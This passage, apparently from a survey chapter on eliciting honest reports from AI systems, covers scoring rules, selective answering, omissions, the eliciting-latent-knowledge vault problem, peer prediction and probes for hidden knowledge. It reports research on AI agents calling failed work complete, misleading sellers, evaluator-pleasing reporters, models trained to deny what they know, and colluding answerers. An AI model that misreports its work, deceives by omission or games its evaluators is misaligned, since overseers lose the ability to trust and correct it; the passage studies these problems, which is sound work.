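But such a score penalizes misreports extremely unevenly. With K = 60, a small misreport near 67% is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily as one of the same size near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a model trained on such a score may learn to predict some probabilities much worse than others. They prove that every score that guarantees a small error is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. If there are several fixed points, these scores still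 give the speaker a reason to prefer the highest or the lowest. The assessor can decide which through its choice of score, but needs to know which is better.

With three or more outcomes, the remedy fails because no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every relation of a given strength between reports and outcomes. When the speaker's influence is weak, the assessor has to accept an error at least proportional to that influence.

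### Training and audits

Another approach is to change how the speaker chooses its report. In one procedure that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, the speaker treats the probability produced by its last report as fixed and chooses the next report to match it. In the example, a speaker that starts at 0% then reports 10%, 16% and 19.6%, gradually approaching 25%. It never considers how its next report might make the event more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures, including some forms of gradient descent, also lead to fixed points under suitable conditions.

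Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes how an AI system might come to exploit its influence over the outcomes it predicts without being trained to. A system that searches for high-scoring predictions could discover that some of them change the outcome. Developers or markets could select systems that happen to exploit their influence. A system trained only on historical data, which its predictions could not affect, might also behave differently once it knows that its predictions can affect outcomes.

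Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers whether audits would help keep a speaker honest. Suppose an event would have a 60% chance without a forecast, and a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the number reported. Under the Brier score, the speaker does best by reporting 65%. If an audit adds an expected penalty of half the square of the gap between the report and 60%, the best report falls to 62.5%. A higher penalty brings it closer to 60%, but never all the way, because a small exaggeration improves the speaker's score in proportion to its size, while the expected penalty grows only with the square of its size.

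Chan's alternative is to pay the speaker a fixed fee and rely on the audit penalty alone. The speaker then gains nothing from influencing the event, so even a light penalty is enough to keep it honest. But the auditor must be able to tell that the right figure was 60% and not 65%. Chan also doubts that anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm as they could on a human expert.

### Forecasts that choose between actions

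Often a forecast changes the outcome only because a listener acts on it. In that case, the listener can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action, because the report can't influence the event once the action is fixed. But the speaker can still influence which action the listener takes, and the listener only sees what happens after that action.

Hudson retells a 2010 example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of success, another has a 25% chance, and the listener takes whichever looks better. If the speaker is honest, the listener takes the first action, and the speaker's expected logarithmic loss is 0.693. If the speaker instead reports a 20% chance for the first action and an honest 25% for the second, the listener takes the second, and the expected loss falls to 0.562. Nobody finds out that the 20% was false, because nobody tries the first action. The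 speaker has no interest in either action for its own sake, and steers the listener to the worse one only because its outcome is more predictable.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single speaker and a listener who always takes the action with the best forecast. Hudson describes two ways around their result. The listener could sometimes choose at random among all the actions and weight the scores accordingly, but would then have to be willing to take bad actions. Or the listener could let the speaker choose the action and reward the speaker in proportion to how good the result is, which requires the listener to put a value on every outcome.

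Hudson's own solution is to ask two or more speakers and give each one its proper score minus the average score of the others. If an action with a predictable outcome raises everyone's score equally, nobody gains from it. The listener compares actions using the most favourable forecast for each, and takes the one that looks best. If two speakers both report 20% for the first action, either could switch to the honest 50%, make the listener take that action, and beat the other by an expected 0.223. Hudson proves that when all the speakers know the true probabilities, the listener takes the best action in every equilibrium, and the speakers' forecasts for that action are honest. In a toy environment, training on this kind of score also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

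The competition cancels only the incentive that comes from the scores. If both speakers also gained more than 0.223 from the second action for some other reason, neither would want to correct the other's forecast of 20%. The listener would again take the worse action, this time with two forecasts supporting it that seem independent.

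## What the speaker leaves out: chosen questions and silence

A proper score covers only the questions a speaker answers, so a speaker can improve its average by answering only the easy ones. Suppose an assessor has 100 questions. The speaker knows that the event has a 95% chance on 50 of them, and knows only that the chance is even on the other 50. An honest report of 95% has an expected Brier loss of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and an honest report of 50% has an expected loss of 0.25. Answering only the easy half lowers the speaker's average expected loss from about 0.149 to 0.0475, although it knows no more than before. Its reports are calibrated in both cases, so a calibration check would not reveal that it skipped half of the questions.

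Selective answering can also rank a less-informed speaker above a better-informed one. A better-informed speaker who knows that the chance is 95% on 80 of the questions, and who answers all 100, averages 0.088. That is a worse score than the less-informed speaker gets by answering 50.

### Questions worth skipping

Forecasters on public platforms choose their own questions, and Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, calculate which ones they should skip to protect their average scores. If a forecaster's average Brier score is p(1 − p), she can expect any question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p to worsen it, even if she knows that probability exactly. A forecaster with an average of 0.149 should therefore skip every question between about 18% and 82%. As her average improves, fewer questions are worth answering, and at 0.0475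 only those below 5% or above 95% are.

If a forecaster's average loss is 0.149, reporting any probability between 39% and 61% will raise that average, even when the likelier result occurs. Sempere and Lawsen accept that skipping questions can help forecasters spend their effort well. But a forecaster's skill at finding easy questions doesn't help a client who needs an answer to a hard one.

Forecasters sometimes skip questions for reasons other than evasion. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, added data on question choice to a statistical model of forecasters' ability. They found that good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and that the model could use this to estimate ability. An assessor could therefore treat answering many questions as some evidence of skill, though this evidence may become unreliable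 once forecasters learn that it counts in their favour.

If leaving questions blank counts against a forecaster, they can answer every question without knowing anything about it. Some platforms add up how much each forecaster beats the others by, instead of averaging it. Sempere and Lawsen prove that under such a rule, copying the average forecast is never worse than leaving a question blank. Suppose two people forecast 40% and 80%, and a third copies their average of 60%. If the event happens, the first two have squared errors of 0.36 and 0.04, and the copier's is 0.16, which is 0.04 lower than their average of 0.20. If it does not happen, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.64, and the copier's is 0.36, again 0.04 lower than their average of 0.40.

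Metaculus also rewarded making many forecasts when Sempere and Lawsen studied it. One of them, then among its top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months just by copying the community's median. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community forecast. Copying also makes the community forecast less useful to others, because old forecasts that nobody updates make the average slower to respond to news.

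A platform can distort reports through how long each question counts. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question stayed open, so a question that closed early gave full weight to the few forecasts made by then. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer no. A report r made during those two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if not. Its expected loss is

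0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest when r is about 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore does best by reporting 74%. The platform could restore honesty by giving those two weeks a weight of 2/52 in both cases. The company behind the platform told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem, and that its professional forecasters used a separate system with a proper rule.

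### Giving silence a score

The simplest remedy is to make every speaker answer the same questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a less demanding version, in which the platform fills in the community median for any question a forecaster skips and averages the forecaster's score over all the questions.

A default forecast works because it scores a blank answer as a report of some probability d. A speaker who believes p then expects to lose (p − d)² more by staying silent than by answering honestly, so silence adds no expected loss only when p equals d. With a default of 50%, the speaker in the opening example has an average loss of 0.149 whether or not it answers the hard half. If it leaves an easy question blank, its expected loss on that question rises by 0.2025.

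The choice of default for unanswered questions depends on what the assessor wants to learn. If the default is the community median, a forecaster who never answers gets the community's score, so the assessor learns little from her average about what she knows. But this rule penalises a knowledgeable forecaster for leaving a bad median uncorrected. With a fixed default, such as the base rate, the assessor can see how much the forecaster herself knows.

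Scoring against a baseline has the same effect if the assessor adds up the improvements. Against a baseline of 50%, the speaker gains 0.2025 on each easy question and expects to gain nothing on the hard ones, for a total of about 10.1 whether or not it skips them. But if the assessor averages over the questions answered, skipping the hard half doubles the result, from 0.101 to 0.2025. If the supply of questions is unlimited, a speaker could raise its total by 0.25 each time it predicts that the sun will rise, so the baseline has to be a forecast that already includes what everyone knows.

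None of these rules removes incentives from outside the score. Suppose a company's AI system believes that a product has a 30% chance of being recalled, and silence is scored as a forecast of the usual rate, 10%. Staying silent adds only 0.04 to the system's expected loss, which the company may accept to keep its customers.

Neither the speaker nor its developer should choose the test questions, since the developer could pick topics on which the system does well. An independent assessor could draw questions at random from those that users ask, and fix the list before anyone knows the outcomes. The speaker then could not avoid hard questions. But the sample would still miss questions that nobody thought to ask.

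### A fact nobody asked about

Suppose a speaker knows that a bridge inspector has taken a bribe and will pass nine bridges in ten whether or not they are sound. A school-bus operator asks how likely the bridge is to pass, and the speaker reports 90%. The report is honest, its expected Brier loss is 0.09, and such reports would be calibrated over many bridges.

The operator knows that 70% of bridges of this age are sound. She assumes that inspections nearly always get it right, so she takes a 90% chance of passing to mean about a 90% chance that the bridge is sound. When it passes, she is almost certain. The right figure is 70% both before and after the inspection, because a pass from this inspector is no evidence that the bridge is sound. By Tarsney's definition, which compares her belief with the one she would hold if fully informed, the forecast has deceived her about the bridge's safety.

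Mentioning the bribe would not change the speaker's score. The speaker has reported everything it knows about whether the bridge will pass, so it is not pooling, which a proper score would penalise. It is silent about a different question, which nobody has asked. Narrow truthfulness also permits this silence.

Competition can give speakers a reason to hold back facts. On Metaculus, the top ten forecasters commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they answered, with a median of 9%. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that these forecasters would comment more if comments did not help rivals. Part of their evidence is that one of the top ten admitted to commenting less after realising this, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

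### Treating silence as bad news

Economists have argued that a speaker who can withhold information but cannot lie will end up disclosing everything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) traces this line of work to models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981.

Suppose an engineer has graded a toll bridge from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The owner wants the public to think well of the bridge, and can publish or withhold the grade but cannot change it. If every owner kept quiet, the public would assume an average grade of 3, so owners with a 4 or 5 would publish. The public would then know that a silent owner has at most a 3, and would assume 2 on average, so owners with a 3 would publish too. Silence would then mean a 1 or a 2, so owners with a 2 would also publish. Only owners with a 1 would have no reason to publish, so the public could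 infer the grade from their silence.

Economists call this process unraveling. It requires that the owner can prove the grade at no cost and that the public knows the owner has one. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unraveling fails when listeners are unsure how much evidence the speaker has and the speaker cannot prove that it has none. If half of all owners never had an inspection, for example, the public has to allow that a silent owner may have no grade, so owners with a 1 or a 2 can hide by staying silent. Silent owners would then average about 2.6, which is better than either of those grades.

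An AI system is probably in the position of those owners. The bus operator has no reason to think the system knows anything about the inspector, so she learns nothing from its silence about him. If the system could prove that it had told her everything, she would learn something when it didn't. But she cannot check a statement such as "I know nothing else that matters here" by examining the bridge, because the statement is about the system's own knowledge.

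The argument also requires that the speaker cannot lie. Kartik studies speakers who can lie but incur a penalty for it. They almost always exaggerate, and a rational listener discounts what they claim. As the penalty grows, they reveal more. In an extension of the model, the speaker can also be vague or silent without penalty. When the speaker's and listener's interests conflict sharply, disclosure then ranges from none, if lying carries no penalty, to full, if lying is impossible. A strictly enforced ban on falsehoods would therefore help with omissions too, since listeners could treat whatever an AI system chose to tell them as proven.

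Listeners would still have to notice what the AI had not told them. Suppose every bridge has a grade, but six listeners in ten assume that an unpublished grade is the average, 3. If owners with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, the other four listeners infer 1.5, the midpoint of those grades, and the average belief is 2.4. Both owners do better than if they had published, because most listeners don't treat silence as a bad sign. Kartik cites experiments in which people revealed more than theory predicts when lying carries no penalty, and disliked lying even then. That is encouraging about speakers, but unraveling also depends on how listeners interpret silence. An assessor who relies on unraveling therefore needs to know how listeners reason, which a listener-independent criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

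### Asking follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues recommend asking follow-up questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification, which could help the bus operator. She could ask how likely the bridge is to be sound if it passes. The honest answer is 70%, and under a Brier score the speaker would lose an extra 0.09 on average by reporting 100%. Her question lets a proper score test the speaker on the missing fact without a model of what she believes. This works only if an engineer later finds out whether the bridge was sound, and many important questions never get such an answer.

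Users can also ask several questions about the same point. Evans and colleagues suggest this mainly for catching honest mistakes, since errors that are at least partly independent tend to produce inconsistent answers. Another option is to ask whether a statement would meet a stricter standard of accuracy than usual.

Questions about the system itself, such as "Is that everything you know about the topic?" and "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?", are less useful. Without reliable tools for looking inside the system, an assessor would have only indirect evidence, such as whether its actions fit its answers. Evans and colleagues think this is acceptable as long as users understand that nobody can verify such answers the way they can verify a claim about the world.

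The method requires a system that is willing to answer many follow-up questions, rarely states negligent falsehoods, and never lies to cover up an earlier failure. Evans and colleagues expect most systems to answer, because a refusal would look suspicious. This is Grossman and Milgrom's argument again, but it works better here because a user who asked a direct question and got no answer has a much better reason for suspicion than one who never knew there was anything to ask.

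### How much language models leave out

Researchers have tested language models for false statements far more than for omissions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and distinguished fabrication (producing false content) from omission and from pragmatic distortion (misleading people with technically true statements). All 50 test fabrication, but only nine test omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none focuses on it.

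Omission is hard to test because someone must first specify what the model should have said. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) does this for customer-service agents with five yes-or-no categories: whether the agent corrected a user's false assumption, offered the available options, explained the rules, explained the consequences, and volunteered relevant information it had looked up.

In medicine, *IatroBench* (2026) separately scores the harm a model does by what it says and the harm it does by leaving things out. All six models tested did some harm by omission. The table shows the average scores for four of them. Higher scores mean more harm.

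| Model | Harm from omissions | Harm from statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |

An assessor who judged only what the models said would rank GPT-5.2 first of these four and Mistral Large last, but Mistral Large does better than GPT-5.2 on omissions. An Opus model gave the scores, so Opus's good result needs confirmation from another judge.

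The most detailed measurements are of coding agents, AI systems that work on software for long periods and report to a supervisor. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents on 37 programming tasks and wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. They questioned the agents in separate copies of each session so the questions would not affect the work. They gave the same questions to a language model that could see either the full record or only the agent's reports.

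| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |
| A reader of the full record | 92.7% |
| A reader of everything shown on the terminal | 73.6% |
| A reader of the agent's reports | 52.0% |

In one session, an agent fixing the web framework Django found that its change could cause a server error for some users after they changed their passwords. Its progress reports did not explain when this would happen, so a supervisor reading them would have had no reason to ask.

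A report has to leave most things out, so the gap of about 41 points does not measure dishonesty. But trivial questions do not explain all of the gap. Two language models independently judged which of a sample of questions mattered to a supervisor, and the gap was still 36 points on the questions both considered relevant. Xu and colleagues also had reports rewritten at the same length with the full record available, which improved the reader's accuracy by only about eight points.

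The reports more often mentioned something without enough detail than left it out entirely. Two people examined a sample of the missing information. One attributed 55% of the gap to insufficient detail and 42% to complete omission, and the other attributed 59% and 34%. Readers did no better when the researchers added a bare mention of a fact to a report, but accuracy on those questions rose by about 19 points when they added the evidence behind it. A rule that only required systems to mention relevant facts might therefore achieve very little.

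These results support asking follow-up questions in one respect, since the agents could nearly always answer them. But Xu and colleagues wrote their questions with the full record in front of them, while a supervisor would have to think of the right questions from the reports alone.

Other agents mislead supervisors about whether the work is finished. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) analyzes 2,157 final reports from agents that build on their own code over many steps. In 52% of the steps that failed, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named specific problems but stopped anyway, usually with plenty of time left. Of the steps that agents called complete without reservation, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Such a report should therefore have raised a supervisor's estimate of the chance of success only from 35% to 43%. Two Claude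 models disclosed gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model did so in more than 37%.

Many of those agents had seen evidence of the defect during the session, but that does not show that they were hiding it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that had to check a mathematical proof with one defective step. When it wrongly approved the proof, it restated that step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. It also claimed that every step came with a justification, though the defective one had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the text. If so, it would have sincerely answered no when asked whether it had found any problems, and that answer would not have helped anyone find the defect.

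A direct question can also fail because of how the user words it. *RealityTest* (2026) measures how often models disclose that they are AI systems, a fact every model could have stated, when people try to find out. In text conversations, models disclosed this 72% of the time when their task was to collect information, but only 23% of the time in financial scams and 17% in dating scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed most often, yet the least effective wordings got the truth from it only 40% of the time. One in ten wordings never got Mistral Large to disclose.

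A true answer may still mislead. In a simulated sale from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had permissive instructions and a strong incentive to sell a used car that had been in two minor collisions. When the buyer asked about accidents, the model mentioned "a couple of very minor cosmetic bumps" and praised the new paintwork. The benchmark classes this answer as misleading but not false. If the buyer had then asked how many collisions the car had been in, it would have been much harder for the model to mislead them without saying something false.

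## States that no observed outcome reveals

Proper scoring rules and calibration checks compare reports with outcomes. Often nobody observes the event itself, so the assessor has to use a proxy, such as a sensor reading or a person's judgement. A speaker then scores best by predicting the proxy, whatever it believes about the event.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner can see the diamond only through a camera. The system has evidence that a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. It assigns a 10% chance to the diamond being in the vault and a 95% chance to a diamond appearing on camera. The owner asks how likely it is that the diamond is in the vault. The table gives the expected Brier loss for two possible reports.

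| Report | Scored on the diamond | Scored on the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.0475 |

If the owner uses the camera to score the report, the system loses far more by being honest than by reporting 95%. The score is still strictly proper, but for the wrong event, because it rewards an accurate forecast of what the camera will show. A calibration check has the same fault. If the system reports 95% in many such cases, the camera will show a diamond in about 95% of them, so the system will appear perfectly calibrated.

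### Proxies that do little harm

A speaker believes an event has probability p and gives probability q to the proxy recording it. When the assessor scores the report against the proxy, the speaker's best report is q, and honestly reporting p adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier loss. A rain gauge that rarely fails is a good proxy because p and q are almost equal.

An assessor can also correct for random errors. Suppose a sensor gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the truth. Then q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so a speaker who believes 10% reports 18%. An assessor who knows the error rate can convert the 18% back to 10%.

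No such formula works for the vault, because the camera's errors depend on what the thief did. The system would report 95% when it thinks the diamond is probably there, and also when it thinks a picture has probably replaced it. The owner cannot use the number to tell the two cases apart.

Human judgement can fail in the same way. Suppose a system believes that a program has a 70% chance of containing a serious bug, but only a 5% chance that the engineer reviewing it will find one. If the engineer's verdict determines the score, the system gets its best expected score by reporting a 5% chance of a bug. A more thorough reviewer would bring the highest-scoring report closer to the honest 70%.

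### Two ways to answer a question about the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the vault to explain how an AI system might know things that its overseers cannot check. The system's predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

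Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. Some might earn a high rating by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video reliably, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a way to ask the predictor whether the video shows what is really happening.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's computations. Developers could train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI operates the vault and people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

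Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor knows into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator instead gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from the video and the actions.

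In easy cases people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies their mistakes.

More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool every camera, and the researchers consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

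The direct translator is also hard to specify, because the AI may not divide the world into the same things people do. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center announced the work and called mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. The centre later held a contest for solutions. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters sensitive to the difference. But a reporter that got both answers wrong would be just as sensitive.

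### What training on behaviour cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show how the facts of a situation affect one another, what a system observes before it answers, and what determines its reward. A fact is latent for the developers if they do not observe it, so the reward cannot depend on it directly.

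They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most likely to be true. An honest guard in the vault example would therefore answer that the diamond is gone. An evaluation simulator, a broader term for the human simulator, gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider right, so it would answer that the diamond is there.

Friedl and colleagues' first theorem concerns learnable mistakes, which an evaluator makes when the system's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If this happens during training, a system that maximises its reward must give the answer it expects the evaluator to accept, even though it believes a different one. They note that a system may still have reason to be honest if the mistakes are unpredictable. If the evaluator errs at random 10% of the time, for example, the answer most likely to be true is also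 the one the evaluator is most likely to approve.

The second theorem applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided it would make some in other situations. Throughout training, a system that aims to state the truth behaves the same as one that aims to match the evaluator. A training method that selects systems only by how well they perform may therefore produce either one, so it cannot guarantee honesty.

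The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad result is. Real training methods may favour one kind of system over another, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. Developers could also use evidence from inside the system, which the theorem doesn't cover. However, the theorem makes the problem easier by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

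Friedl and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with enough information to determine the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers wherever they can check them.

They distinguish their problem from the one that proper scores solve. Proper scoring assumes that a speaker has fixed goals and rewards it for its current report. Developers who train an AI system are shaping its goals, and want it to answer honestly later, when no score rewards its answers. A system that reported honestly to earn a score during training might not do so after deployment.

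### Using other speakers' answers as the outcome

Peer prediction scores speakers when nobody will ever learn the truth. It rewards a speaker whose answer helps predict what other speakers say.

Suppose a diamond is equally likely to be in a vault or stolen. Two systems inspect the vault separately, and each gets a clue, "safe" or "stolen", that is right 80% of the time. The assessor converts the first system's answer into a forecast of the second's and gives the first system the forecast's Brier score. If the first system's clue is "safe", the chance that the second has the same clue is

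0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the first system honestly answers "safe", the assessor forecasts a 68% chance that the second will also answer "safe", and the expected loss is 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.22. If the first answers "stolen", the forecast falls to 32%, and the expected loss rises by (0.68 − 0.32)² to about 0.35. The first system therefore does best by being honest, provided the second is honest too.

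If the second system always answers "safe", the first does best by always answering "safe" too. The assessor's forecast of 68% then has a loss of 0.32², or about 0.10, less than half the loss from honesty. Always answering "safe" is therefore an equilibrium, even though the answers carry no information about the vault.

Some versions avoid rewarding this by paying a speaker only for improving the forecast:

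ln P(other's answer, given this answer) − ln P(other's answer).

If both systems always answer "safe", the assessor can predict each answer without seeing the other, so they earn nothing. In the example, two honest systems earn 0.066 each on average, but so do two systems that always swap "safe" and "stolen", because their answers agree just as often.

In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, many people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, so it scores well if it is more common than people expected. Suppose the average predictions are 10% for "stolen" and 90% for "safe", but 30% of people answer "stolen". That answer scores ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, while "safe" scores ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25, although most people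 gave it. A separate logarithmic score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Honest answers score higher because people who have seen signs of a theft have reason to think that others have seen them too, so they expect "stolen" to be more common than people predict on average. Unlike in the case of the two inspectors, the assessor doesn't need to know how reliable the clues are. But the argument requires many respondents who start with the same beliefs about the world and draw similar conclusions from similar evidence. Everyone could also agree to answer "safe" and to predict that everyone will, and their answers would then score zero and reveal nothing.

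Neither method solves the problem with the camera. Suppose the two inspectors can also see the camera's picture, which shows a diamond half the time. If both report what it shows, they always agree, and under the improved payment each earns ln 2 (about 0.69), roughly ten times what they earn by honestly reporting their clues. Language models trained on similar text might likewise agree by reporting what people commonly believe.

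### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in log probability, which can be computed without the right answer.

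Qiu and colleagues prove that if the participants and experts all start with the same probabilities for one another's answers, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They call this assumption unrealistic, and prove an approximate version for large, varied groups whose starting beliefs differ. Both results assume that a dishonest participant can only change its own honest answer according to some rule. The proofs therefore do not rule out that participants coordinate on something else they can all see, such as the camera's picture.

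The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. The researchers had correct answers to all the questions but used them only to measure the results.

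The scores are less reliable for judging a single answer. Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, where chance would give 50%.

Results also varied by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method did best in mathematics and science, where assessors can often check answers in other ways.

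Small experts often worked better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert learns more from other participants' answers, so a misleading answer makes its predictions worse. In one comparison, the scores from an expert with 7 billion parameters were negatively correlated with correctness.

The number of deceptive participants matters too. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher with one deceptive participant, but deceptive answers scored higher with two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, and results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues have not proved that the method withstands collusion, which is a serious gap if the participants are copies of one model with the same reason to deceive.

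### Models that know more than they say

Researchers can study unstated knowledge by choosing facts they can check. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model learned the user's gender from 500 question-and-answer examples. The answers suited a user of one gender but never stated which, and further examples taught the model to deny knowing the gender.

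To check that the model had learned the user's gender, the researchers asked it questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on that gender. The original model did no better than chance, while the trained one did about as well as a model that had been told the gender. A second language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess the secret. It did best with methods that had the trained model continue a text instead of answering a question. Tools for reading the trained model's internal activations also helped, but less.

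A secret that researchers train into a model may be easier to find than one that arises in other ways. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor political topics. They wrote 960 questions on 12 such topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model's answers and checked with another model.

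The Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answered correctly, which is evidence that they knew the facts. When shown their own answers, the models identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Training on honest answers about unrelated subjects was among the most reliable ways to make the models more truthful, but no method removed all the falsehoods. Because the researchers chose questions that the models answered badly, the results do not show how often they state falsehoods in general.

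A model that is hiding nothing can also fail to state what it knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often different methods ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. One method was a probe of the model's internal activations. The others used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to an answer being true.

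On average the probe ranked answers 40% better than the best method based on output (57% better for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 7% to 9% of questions, depending on how strictly the researchers counted, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. When they asked Gemma who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, it usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

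Gekhman and colleagues treat this as a limitation in how models generate answers. It is also a problem for honesty tests that ask a neutral question several times, as MASK does. Such a test would probably record BMW as Gemma's belief and count the answer as honest, despite the probe's evidence that the model had better information.

Probes can also work on models that give wrong answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt, and probes usually still recovered these models' knowledge. In the vault case, though, a probe has the same weakness as a reporter. Developers can train it only on cases where they know the truth, and in those cases a probe that detects what people would believe performs just as well as one that detects the system's knowledge.

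### Making more questions checkable

Whether an assessor can score a report often depends on what observation is possible and how much it costs.

| Question | What an assessor could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | A rain gauge | The gauge may fail |
| Is the diamond in the vault? | The inside of the vault | Someone has to open it |
| Does the program contain a serious bug? | A failure in use, or a deeper review | The bug may stay hidden for years |
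| Would a rejected plan have worked? | Nothing, unless someone tries it | Trying it may be costly or dangerous |
| Did the system tell all it knew? | Only indirect evidence, such as its actions or activations | Nobody can observe its knowledge directly |

Better instruments can make a previously unobservable state observable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope and found that its calculated position was wrong by one degree. Before that night, an assessor could have judged a forecast of its position only against other astronomers' opinions.

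Some questions need no new instrument, only an occasional expensive check. Suppose the diamond's owner opens the vault in a random 5% of cases, after the system has reported, and has an expert examine the stone. If the owner scores only those reports, the system does best by being honest every time, because it cannot tell which reports will count. If the owner also scores the other 95% on the camera, the best report in the earlier example is

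0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.91.

The owner should therefore leave the camera out of the score, even though this means discarding most of the data.

Random checks have to cover hard cases as well as easy ones. If the owner can never open certain vaults, the system can learn which ones they are, and the score gives it no incentive to be honest about them. The same applies to a plan too dangerous to try. Developers have to hope that honesty learned on checkable cases carries over to such questions, and Friedl and colleagues prove that training on behaviour alone cannot guarantee this.

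## What training language models on proper scores has shown

Developers who can check a model's answers can train it partly on a proper score of its stated confidence. Several research groups have tried this, mostly on question answering and mathematics.

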